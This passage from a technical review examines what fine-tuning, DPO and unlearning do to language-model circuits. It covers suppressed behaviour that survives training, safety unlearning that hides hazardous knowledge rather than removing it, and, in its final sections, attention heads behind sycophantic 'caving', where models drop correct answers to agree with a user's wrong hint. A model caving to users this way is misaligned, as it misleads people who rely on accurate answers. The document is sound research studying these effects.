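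Luo and colleagues tested the difference between a steady push and random wandering. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in, for example, six interchangeable ways. The fine-tuning text used only three of the six, so the model had to stop writing the other three but got no practice reading them.

Deleted expansions soon fell from half of all expansions in the model's own text to almost none. To check whether the model could still interpret them, the researchers replaced a permitted expansion in a prompt with a deleted one of the same meaning, then compared the internal vectors from which the model predicts the next token. The vectors for the two prompts stayed almost identical until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps than it took to nearly eliminate the deleted expansions from the model's text.

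They then varied the learning rate, $\eta$. A steady gradient needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ to move a weight a given distance, while random steps need a number proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Tripling the learning rate made the model stop writing the deleted expansions about three times sooner, which matches a steady gradient, and lose their representations about nine times sooner, which matches random steps. In another run, they changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the top one. The loss then no longer pushed against the deleted expansions, but their representations decayed at the same time as before. Noise alone seems to have destroyed the representations.

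Noise can reach a circuit that gets no gradient of its own, because other circuits share some of its weights. *What Should We Freeze?* estimates the damage. If all weights take steps of equal size with independent signs, the expected disturbance from changing $W_{ij}$ is proportional to

$$r_i^2\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2],$$

where $x_j$ is the input to that weight on text from the old task and $r_i$ is how strongly later layers amplify the output. English training may jiggle a weight that French also uses. The harm to French then depends on how active that weight's input is on French text, which the training never measures.

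### Little pressure to delete

A circuit that no longer helps may cost almost nothing to keep. The main general force against it is weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight slightly at each step. If the gradient leaves a weight alone, then after $t$ steps

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w_0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Suppose a developer uses a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.1 and 5,000 steps. The weight keeps $(1-0.000002)^{5000}$ of its value, or about 99%. In an attention head, the queries and the keys would both shrink by 1%, which lowers the scores that compare them by 2%. Halving the weight would take about 350,000 steps.

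With LoRA, weight decay can help preserve a pretrained circuit, because it shrinks only the added product $BA$ and so moves the layer's weights back towards their pretrained values.

Luo and colleagues varied this pressure directly. When they added enough weight decay, the model lost the representations of the deleted expansions after roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps (500,000 with the example's values), sooner than noise alone would have destroyed them. When they pulled the weights towards their pretrained values, the model lost the representations later or not at all. Neither change affected how quickly the model stopped writing the deleted expansions. Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct experimental support, though the experiments used a small model of an artificial language.

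Another way to test whether fine-tuning puts only weak pressure on a model to shrink its circuits is to compare it with training that applies strong pressure. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes training that deliberately shrinks the circuit behind a behaviour. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, followed by the same circuit search, left circuits about half the size of those in the model before fine-tuning but still 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones. The condensed circuit was smaller in 28 of 32 comparisons. Much of what a circuit search finds after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore unnecessary for the behaviour, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

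### Small and low-dimensional updates

Fine-tuning might also spare circuits because it changes so little. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed measuring how little it needs to change by restricting the update to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the shortest $z$ that achieves most of the gain from full fine-tuning, and they found it to be surprisingly small for pretrained language models. LoRA applies a similar idea to each matrix.

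A low-rank update changes a layer's output only for inputs that have a component in a few directions. If LoRA adds a rank-8 update $BA$ to a weight matrix in a layer of width 4,096, the matrix's output is unchanged for inputs with $Ax=0$, which fill at least 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average only 0.2% of its squared length in the other eight. But training does not choose the update's directions at random, so low rank limits how many things an update can change without guaranteeing which ones it leaves intact. For example, if a head's output matrix contains a term $uv^\top$ that copies names, the rank-one update $-uv^\top$ deletes it completely.

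The updates in released models are also not low-rank. Wang compared eight base models of up to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions and found that post-training had changed nearly every matrix. In 87 of the 88 layers in three Qwen models, a low-rank copy of the changes accurate to within 5% took more space than the layer itself. The part of the change that matters for behaviour could still be low-dimensional, and the rest could be noise.

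The updates were small, however, ranging from 0.6% of the size of the weights in Mistral-7B to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When Wang shuffled the order of the neurons in one layer, which does not change what the layer computes, the similarity fell to 0.002. The high similarity therefore means that individual neurons kept their places, so a researcher can at least start by comparing each neuron with the one in the same position in the other checkpoint. Longer training can break this correspondence. Qwen's code and mathematics models, made by continued pretraining on specialised text, had similarities of only 0.53–0.75 to their general base models.

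A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. When Wang put the base model's layers back into the instruction-tuned Mistral, the model went back to continuing the prompt instead of following instructions, so an average weight change of 0.6% accounted for much of that difference. Some weights may not change at all because small updates are lost to rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning left many weights unchanged only when training used bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse and performance stayed the same.

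If the updates are small enough, one can treat the network as linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J_{\theta_0}(x)\,\Delta\theta.$$

The matrix $J_{\theta_0}(x)$ describes how each output responds to each weight in the pretrained model. The approximation keeps this matrix fixed, so under it fine-tuning only recombines responses that pretraining has already built. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, 2 and 3, outputs 6 for an input of 1. If both weights rise by 0.1, the approximation gives 6.5 and the network gives 6.51. If both rise by 1, the approximation gives 11 and the network gives 12. The approximation is less accurate for the larger changes because it ignores how changing one weight alters the effect of changing the other.

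Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised copy of their transformer alongside the real one. The copy dropped expansions at the lowest level of the grammar, which govern neighbouring tokens, as fast as the real model did, but its speed didn't match at the higher levels. The linear approximation describes the start of fine-tuning well, but it cannot explain why circuits survive the rest, because linearising a model means treating the effect of each weight change on its output as fixed.

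### Parts that serve many tasks

A head that serves many tasks might persist because changing it would harm all of them. The best-known example of such sharing is in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming an object's colour overlap. The shared heads include most of those that copy the answer. The main difference is that in the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer the copying away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads steer it towards the object in the question.

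Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but suppressed the right and wrong colours alike. When they adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave as it does with names, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later copying heads responded as the indirect-object circuit predicts. A change to one of these shared heads would therefore probably affect both tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* similarly found that removing one task's heads and MLP blocks damaged other tasks almost as much as the task itself.

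That does not yet explain persistence, because harm to another task restrains fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning data include that task. Suppose a head's strength is $s=1$ after pretraining. The new task's loss is $(s-2)^2$, which is lowest at $s=2$, and an old task's loss is $(s-1)^2$, which is lowest at $s=1$. Training on both equally stops at $s=1.5$. Training on the new task alone moves $s$ to 2 and raises the old task's loss from 0 to 1, but that increase has no effect on the training. Sharing may even make a head more likely to change, since a head that helps with the new task gets a gradient that an inactive head does not.

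The argument is more plausible when the post-training data is broad, or for operations such as copying a word, which almost any text requires. Merullo and colleagues did not fine-tune their model, and there seem to be no direct tests of whether shared heads survive better than unshared ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also cautions that their result shows only that reuse can occur, and that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

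### Staying near the base model's outputs

When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, developers want the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise, for a given prompt,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore equal the same constant $\mu$ for every answer:

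$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\mu.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the ideal solution stated earlier:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference is the base model, which gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second gets $0.1\times e^{2}$, or about 0.74. Dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would give the second answer more than 99.9% of the time, and without the penalty it would always give the second answer.

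The penalty depends only on output probabilities for the prompts used in training. Two networks that compute the same outputs by different algorithms incur the same penalty, so the penalty alone cannot preserve a circuit. It may help indirectly by limiting how much the outputs change, which reduces the need to change the circuits that produce them. But a model whose outputs stay closer to the original's does not always keep more of the original circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one model with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, even though it changed the outputs more.

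Reinforcement learning can also keep a model close to the base model without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only correct answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, it kept much more of its performance on unrelated benchmarks than models trained on supplied answers did.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it generates. Suppose it gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last two are correct. If training keeps only correct samples, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, in the same ratio as before. Supervised training on examples that always give the third answer raises its probability to 1. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 after on-policy training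 and 2.30 after supervised training. They prove that on-policy training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest such divergence, provided that rewards are right-or-wrong and the set of policies the model can represent meets further conditions.

Two experiments tested this explanation. Reinforcement learning usually combines learning from the network's own answers with learning to avoid wrong ones, and the first experiment separated the two. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that learned from other models' wrong answers caused about as much as supervised training. The second experiment used a small image task with many equally correct ways to label each digit, which made it possible to calculate the labelling closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on that labelling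 caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from which answers the network learned, and supervised training on the right answers could have the same advantage.

In the image task, the divergence from the base model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, as measured by performance on old tasks. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34–58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52–55%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of why a larger divergence causes more forgetting. The weak link between activation changes and forgetting suggests that a model can keep its old abilities while its internals change considerably.

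### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a more general reason for models to keep what they learned in pretraining. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as compression of a dataset. Let $D_1$ be a large pretraining set and $D_2$ a much smaller alignment set. If a developer then trains the model on a little more data, $D_3$, it compresses both earlier sets worse, but compression of $D_2$ worsens about $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as fast as compression of $D_1$, or about 1,000 times as fast if $D_1$ is 1,000 times as large. They call this tendency elasticity, and compare the datasets to springs whose stiffness is proportional to their size.

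The proof assumes that the probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns account for most of the text. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. The proof also assumes that training on one dataset after another amounts to compressing all of them together, which is more doubtful. The order of the datasets would then make no difference, but a model in fine-tuning trains only on the newest data, and networks often forget older data for that reason. The theorem also covers only the text a model predicts, and different circuits could predict the same text equally well.

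In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although the losses in the closest pair were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The researchers infer that models return towards pretraining more easily than they move away from it. However, the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been more predictable, which would also lower the loss.

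They also fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples in the first round lost the safe or positive behavior faster in the second. The drop was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining. The theorem does not directly predict the effect of more first-round examples, since it compares two datasets within one model. If anything, the spring analogy suggests the opposite effect, because a larger set of safe answers should be a stiffer spring.

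Later work by Luo and colleagues suggests a simpler reason why old behaviour can return quickly, which is that its representations are still there. They trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Within 100 steps, it could no longer write French well. When they reintroduced French before its representations had decayed, the model recovered it immediately. Once the representations had decayed, the model relearned French much less readily. They saw a similar pattern with English and Turkish, but Qwen code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters lost a behaviour before its representation only in some cases.

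## What happens to a circuit when its behaviour is trained away?

A model can lose a behaviour in fine-tuning and still keep most of what it needs to produce that behaviour, as happened with French in Luo and colleagues' model. In such a case, fine-tuning may have deleted the computation behind the behaviour, blocked that computation's output later in the model, or shifted the model's activations so that they no longer trigger it.

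### Deletion, blocking and steering away

An MLP neuron with input vector $k$ and output vector $v$ adds $\sigma(k\cdot x)\,v$ to the residual stream $x$. If $\sigma$ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, $k\cdot x=3$ on some prompt, and each unit of activation adds 2 to the score of a swear word, then the neuron adds 6 to that score.

Fine-tuning could delete this contribution by shrinking $v$ to zero. It could instead cancel it by training a later component to subtract 6. Or it could make earlier layers add a shift $\delta$ with $k\cdot\delta=-4$, so that $k\cdot(x+\delta)=-1$ and the neuron does not activate. The model's output is the same in each case, but two measurements inside the fine-tuned model can distinguish them.

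| Measurement | Deletion | Blocking | Steering away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron's contribution on the prompt | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Its contribution when it receives the base model's $x$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The second measurement is a form of cross-model patching. Many studies instead retrain the model on the lost behaviour and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it. Faster relearning suggests that something useful remained in the weights, but it can't distinguish blocking from steering.

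### A wrapper over an intact capability

The best-known evidence for something like blocking dates from 2023 and comes from models far smaller than current ones. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wanted to know in advance what their models could do. They count a model as having a capability if a linear probe at some layer can read the correct result for every input in a stated domain. By this definition, a model can keep a capability that its answers no longer show.

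The researchers first used Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into transformer weights, to build models that count the letter "a" in a string. They then fine-tuned these models to count "b". In some experiments the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so a model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding that amount.

The second kind of model, with about 3 million parameters, learned to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols until only letters remain. Each prompt named a task and a letter, which was "b" in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of pretraining prompts. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count only b's for 10,000 steps, at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. The strings with the shortcut always had one more b than a.

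When "b" had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned models did well only on test strings where the shortcut worked, and they seemed to forget how to count a's. But at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the models worse at counting b's. Jain and colleagues call such neurons a wrapper, meaning a small, localised transformation on top of an older capability. The researchers chose the neurons whose removal most helped with counting a's, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, removing so few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count a's that the rest of the network lacks.

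Two other tests support this. In most settings, probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model, at about the same depth as before. In the compiled models, attention usually stayed on the a's even after the models were trained to count b's. So the old computation was still running, and a later step changed its result.

Further training on counting a's restored the ability quickly. The models needed 100 to 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining. If it had been rare, they needed about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had previously learned to count only b's. The wrapper account was meant mainly for the rare case, where the models needed only a third fewer steps than that comparison model.

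Jain and colleagues also trained language models on simple children's stories, some of which had a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The most effective of their three methods cut twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a comparison model pretrained on stories without twists. They then trained all the models to write twists.

| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
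|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The head start is visible but short-lived. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each was calculated from very few stories. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

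### When the capability really changed

Fine-tuning did alter the old computation in some of these experiments. In the compiled models, attention moved off the a's only when the learning rate was large and the shortcut was absent. Without the shortcut, the number of a's does not predict the number of b's, so no wrapper around the old count could solve the task. In the grammar models, probes could no longer recover the number of a's only when "b" had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used the higher of the two learning rates, which was only a tenth of the pretraining rate.

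Models also did not usually learn a wrapper when pretraining had given them a better capability. If "b" had been common in pretraining, they learned to count b's properly even when most of the fine-tuning strings offered the shortcut, as long as some did not. The finding that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities therefore depends on gentle training and on a pretrained capability that is good enough for the new data. The results for Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers depended on the learning rate in the same way.

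### Preference training and toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (January 2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues described a case that looks more like steering. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, before and after preference training with DPO.

The researchers first trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless comments, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out comments. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space. They then searched the MLP neurons for output vectors close to this direction and selected 128. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words as well as "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional" and "arrogant". On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, subtracting the layer 19 vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from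 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector affects what the model writes.

DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score to 0.208. Yet every set of weights in the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the input and output vectors of the toxic neurons. Those neurons were simply less active, because the residual stream that reached them had moved. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two models' streams, then

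$$k\cdot(x+\delta) < k\cdot x$$

for a toxic neuron with input vector $k$.

Lee and colleagues traced $\delta$ to small changes in the output vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to $\delta$, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function gives a neuron that is "off" a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a negative activation by a change against $\delta$ gives a push along $\delta$. Suppose 50,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and each output vector moves 0.001 against $\delta$. Together they push the residual stream $50{,}000\times0.05\times0.001=2.5$ along $\delta$, although no single vector has changed much.

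This differs from the wrappers, which were concentrated in a few neurons in the later half of the network. Lee and colleagues suggest the difference may come from DPO's Kullback–Leibler penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. That is a conjecture, because the penalty acts on outputs rather than weights, and the two studies differ in their models, tasks and data.

Behaviour that developers have suppressed in deployed models has sometimes returned, as one would expect if training often leaves the underlying machinery in place.

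### Larger models and a correction

DPO also makes small, widely spread changes in larger models, but the toxic neurons turned out to matter much less than the GPT-2 study implied. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each base model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

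| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Base model, 256 toxic neurons patched | Base model, four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much every MLP neuron wrote along the toxic direction before and after training. Slightly more than half wrote less toxicity afterwards, and the others wrote more. They sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups reproduced at least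 85% of DPO's effect in every model.

Patching these neurons works partly because they were chosen for having changed in the direction that reduces toxicity. In two models, patching them reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably because it left out the neurons that had changed in the wrong direction. The obviously toxic neurons contribute little on their own, which is the more informative result. DPO turned down neurons that write towards toxicity and turned up neurons that write against it, so its effect combines steering with something closer to blocking.

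A single direction may also be too simple to represent toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, and the neurons no longer fitted neatly into the four groups.

*MetaSteer* (2026) gives the steering idea a more formal basis. For a single next token, the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ is

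$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h(x)\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}),$$

where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state and $e_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. Moving $h$ along the difference between the two unembedding vectors therefore raises the preference directly. *MetaSteer* approximates the whole effect of DPO as adding one fixed direction, $h_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx h_0(x)+\alpha d^\star$. The first equation is exact, but the second holds only for small changes, and neither shows what happened to components in earlier layers.

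Similar evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning in Qwen and Gemma models appeared to shift representations shared across languages, and to suppress knowledge more than remove it.

Accuracy alone can't show whether training has removed a circuit or only suppressed its effect. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activations as well as their answers, then retrained the models to see what they recovered. One method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the text it was meant to forget from 78.9% to 71.0%, and a single pass of retraining on that text raised it to about 77%. The activations had changed little, and Xu and colleagues note that small changes near the output can disrupt a model's answers while leaving features in earlier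 layers intact.

Some models had permanent losses after repeated rounds of unlearning, but they usually lost unrelated abilities too. In one case, the forgetting was both limited to the target and apparently permanent. Some of the recovery in the retraining test may have been ordinary learning, because a model that had never seen the text would also improve by training on it.

### A fresh network with the same outputs

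If a suppressed ability returns quickly because of what remains in the weights, a new network trained only to copy the model's outputs should not regain it as quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English.

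They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly, so judging by their outputs, neither was better at Korean than a model that had never been trained on it. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

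The student that started with bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the student that started with random weights, which was about as slow as the English-only teacher. A similar experiment with multiplication and division had the same result. Since the two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must come from their starting weights. This answers the objection to the previous experiment, because the English-only teacher provides a baseline for how fast ordinary learning would be.

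Lee, Foote and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights survived. They suppressed an ability with a standard unlearning method, damaged the resulting weights $\theta$, and trained the damaged network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The damaged weights were

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha=0$ the network keeps all its weights, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it starts afresh. The higher $\alpha$ was, the more slowly the suppressed ability returned. For Korean, the relationship was roughly a straight line and was already visible at $\alpha=0.2$, but for multiplication and division $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than how far the old weights shrank.

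More heavily damaged networks also needed more training to recover their other abilities, and that extra training may have removed some of what was left. The evidence from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, is also weaker. A milder version of the procedure slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered general test scores by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think the cause may be too little retraining, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus contained.

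These experiments show that persistence depends on shared weights, but they do not identify the circuits involved. The bilingual student may still have had working Korean circuits that something else blocked, or it may have kept only weights that let training rebuild those circuits quickly.

### What "intact but unused" means

A component is intact but unused on a set of prompts if its computation persists but its use does not.

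In the wrapper experiments, the counter of a's was intact after fine-tuning, and the model still used it. The fine-tuned model reached its answer by adding one to the number of a's, so removing the counter should have broken the new behaviour as well as the old one. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 come closer to being intact but unused, but they were only less active on average, on prompts chosen for their toxic completions, and may be active on other text.

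Ablation can mislead researchers here. The blocked neuron in the example adds 6 to a word's score, and a later component subtracts 6. If researchers ablate only the neuron, the later component still subtracts 6, so the score falls from 0 to −6. This makes the model seem to rely on the neuron to produce the word, although the later component exactly cancels the neuron's effect in the intact model. Researchers would have to ablate both components to see that they offset each other.

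In the base model, "this neuron promotes swearing" describes something the neuron does, but after fine-tuning the evidence may support only the claim that it would promote swearing if it received its old inputs. Whether that is enough for the neuron to have a function depends on the account of function. This conditional claim may also stop being true, because further training can change the neuron, even though an inactive component receives little gradient of its own. For the Korean model, the evidence doesn't support even the conditional claim, since nobody has located the components it would apply to.

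## How does post-training put inherited circuits to use?

Developers usually fine-tune a base model to get a behaviour that it lacks or shows too rarely. Post-training can sometimes produce that behaviour by using a circuit that the model learned in pretraining. It can switch the circuit on, so that the circuit affects answers on a kind of input where it had almost no effect before. It can strengthen an effect that the circuit already had. Or it can redirect the circuit, so that later layers turn the same signal into different behaviour.

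Fine-tuning can switch on an inherited attention head, strengthen it, or redirect its signal, and each change calls for a different test. Suppose that in ordinary prose, a head in a base model adds 2 to the score of any answer the user suggests, but in a chat transcript it adds nothing. Fine-tuning has switched the head on if it now adds 2 in chat as well, and strengthened it if it now adds 3 in prose. Fine-tuning has redirected the head's signal if the head still writes the same vector but a later layer now responds to that vector by producing "Let me check".

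| Change | Test | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on | Supply what the base model lacks through its prompt or activations, without changing its weights, then patch the component | The behaviour appears, and patching the component undoes it |
| Strengthening | Run both models on the same prompts, then transfer the component's activity from one to the other | The component matters in both models, and the transfer moves the size of the effect towards the other model's |
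| Redirecting | Put the same signal into both models | The two models respond differently |

Switching on and strengthening differ only in degree, since a head that adds 0.1 in chat is still slightly active. Training on arithmetic improved entity tracking mainly by strengthening an inherited circuit.

### Giving in to a hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one behaviour, which they call caving, through successive stages of post-training. A model caves when it answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". Caving is a simple form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often blame alignment training for sycophancy, because the people who rate answers can prefer agreement.

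The cue took one of four forms: the user's suggestion of the wrong option, a false record of the model having already chosen it, an irrelevant fact about it, or an earlier copy of the question with the wrong answer marked. Instruction-tuned models switched to the wrong option on 4% to 98% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model and the cue.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched each head, replacing its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many answers returned to the correct option, then patched the top eight together on held-out cases. This reversed 92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases had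 also been used to select the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight reversed only 44%.

The four cues share a mechanism. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, heads selected using three cues still reversed 60–98% of the switched answers when tested on the fourth. This rules out the possibility that the eight heads chosen using all four cues were simply two for each cue.

How the heads work together is less certain. Some heads, the readers, attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option. Others, the writers, usually attend elsewhere, but patching them reverses many answers. The letter also appears in the list of options, so a reader may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, patching a single reader had almost no effect. The researchers tested the route from readers to writers only in the small Gemma-2-2b, where the writers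 also passed on the effects of randomly chosen heads.

### Heads that predate alignment

If alignment had built caving into the weights of these heads, replacing those weights with the base model's should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from the Llama base model into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of the same model. Tulu caved on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and 81–82% after it. The result was similar in Gemma-2-2b.

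This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because restoring six heads may be a very small intervention. Wang's comparison of released models showed that post-training usually changes weights only slightly. The restored heads also still receive their inputs from the aligned model's other layers. Copied weights can matter in this set-up, since copying just the MLPs of the first two layers from the tuned model into the base model raised caving from 21% to 57%. The copied weights of the six heads therefore don't account for the difference between the two models, but the layers that feed those heads may.

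Base models also abandon correct answers when given the cue, but this is easy to miss because researchers usually compare models in chat format. Many base models can hardly answer questions in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Gupta and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison in plain text, counting only questions that both the base and post-trained versions of a model answered correctly without the cue.

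| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat, base | Chat, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to cause caving in four of the six models. In plain text, tuning significantly reduces caving in four models and increases it only in OLMo-2-7B. That increase is no longer statistically significant when the researchers score the model's written text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

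### Switching the heads on in chat

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the least training that would make a base model accept a suggested wrong answer in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On 400 prompts, the fine-tuned model chose the suggested wrong option 86–94% of the time, depending on which examples were sampled. The base model did so about 21% of the time before this fine-tuning, and the full supervised model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time.

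Patching the same eight heads undid 54–73% of the switched answers in the three models trained on generic examples, while patching random heads undid at most 3%. Even training on 200 examples of computer code raised caving to about the level of the full supervised model, and the eight heads accounted for 37–58% of the switched answers in that case.

Training might have built the mechanism in those 50 steps, so experiments that did not change the weights provide better evidence. Adding eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22% to 69%. Patching six of the heads reversed 53% of the answer switches that the added turns caused, and nearly all of this effect came from the writer heads.

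The chat format itself seems to matter. Gupta and colleagues rewrote the same eight exchanges as questions and answers without speaker labels. The base model answered 41 prompts correctly after both versions. It caved on 19 of these after the chat version and on none after the question-and-answer version. They had not planned this comparison, and the 41 prompts come from only 11 questions.

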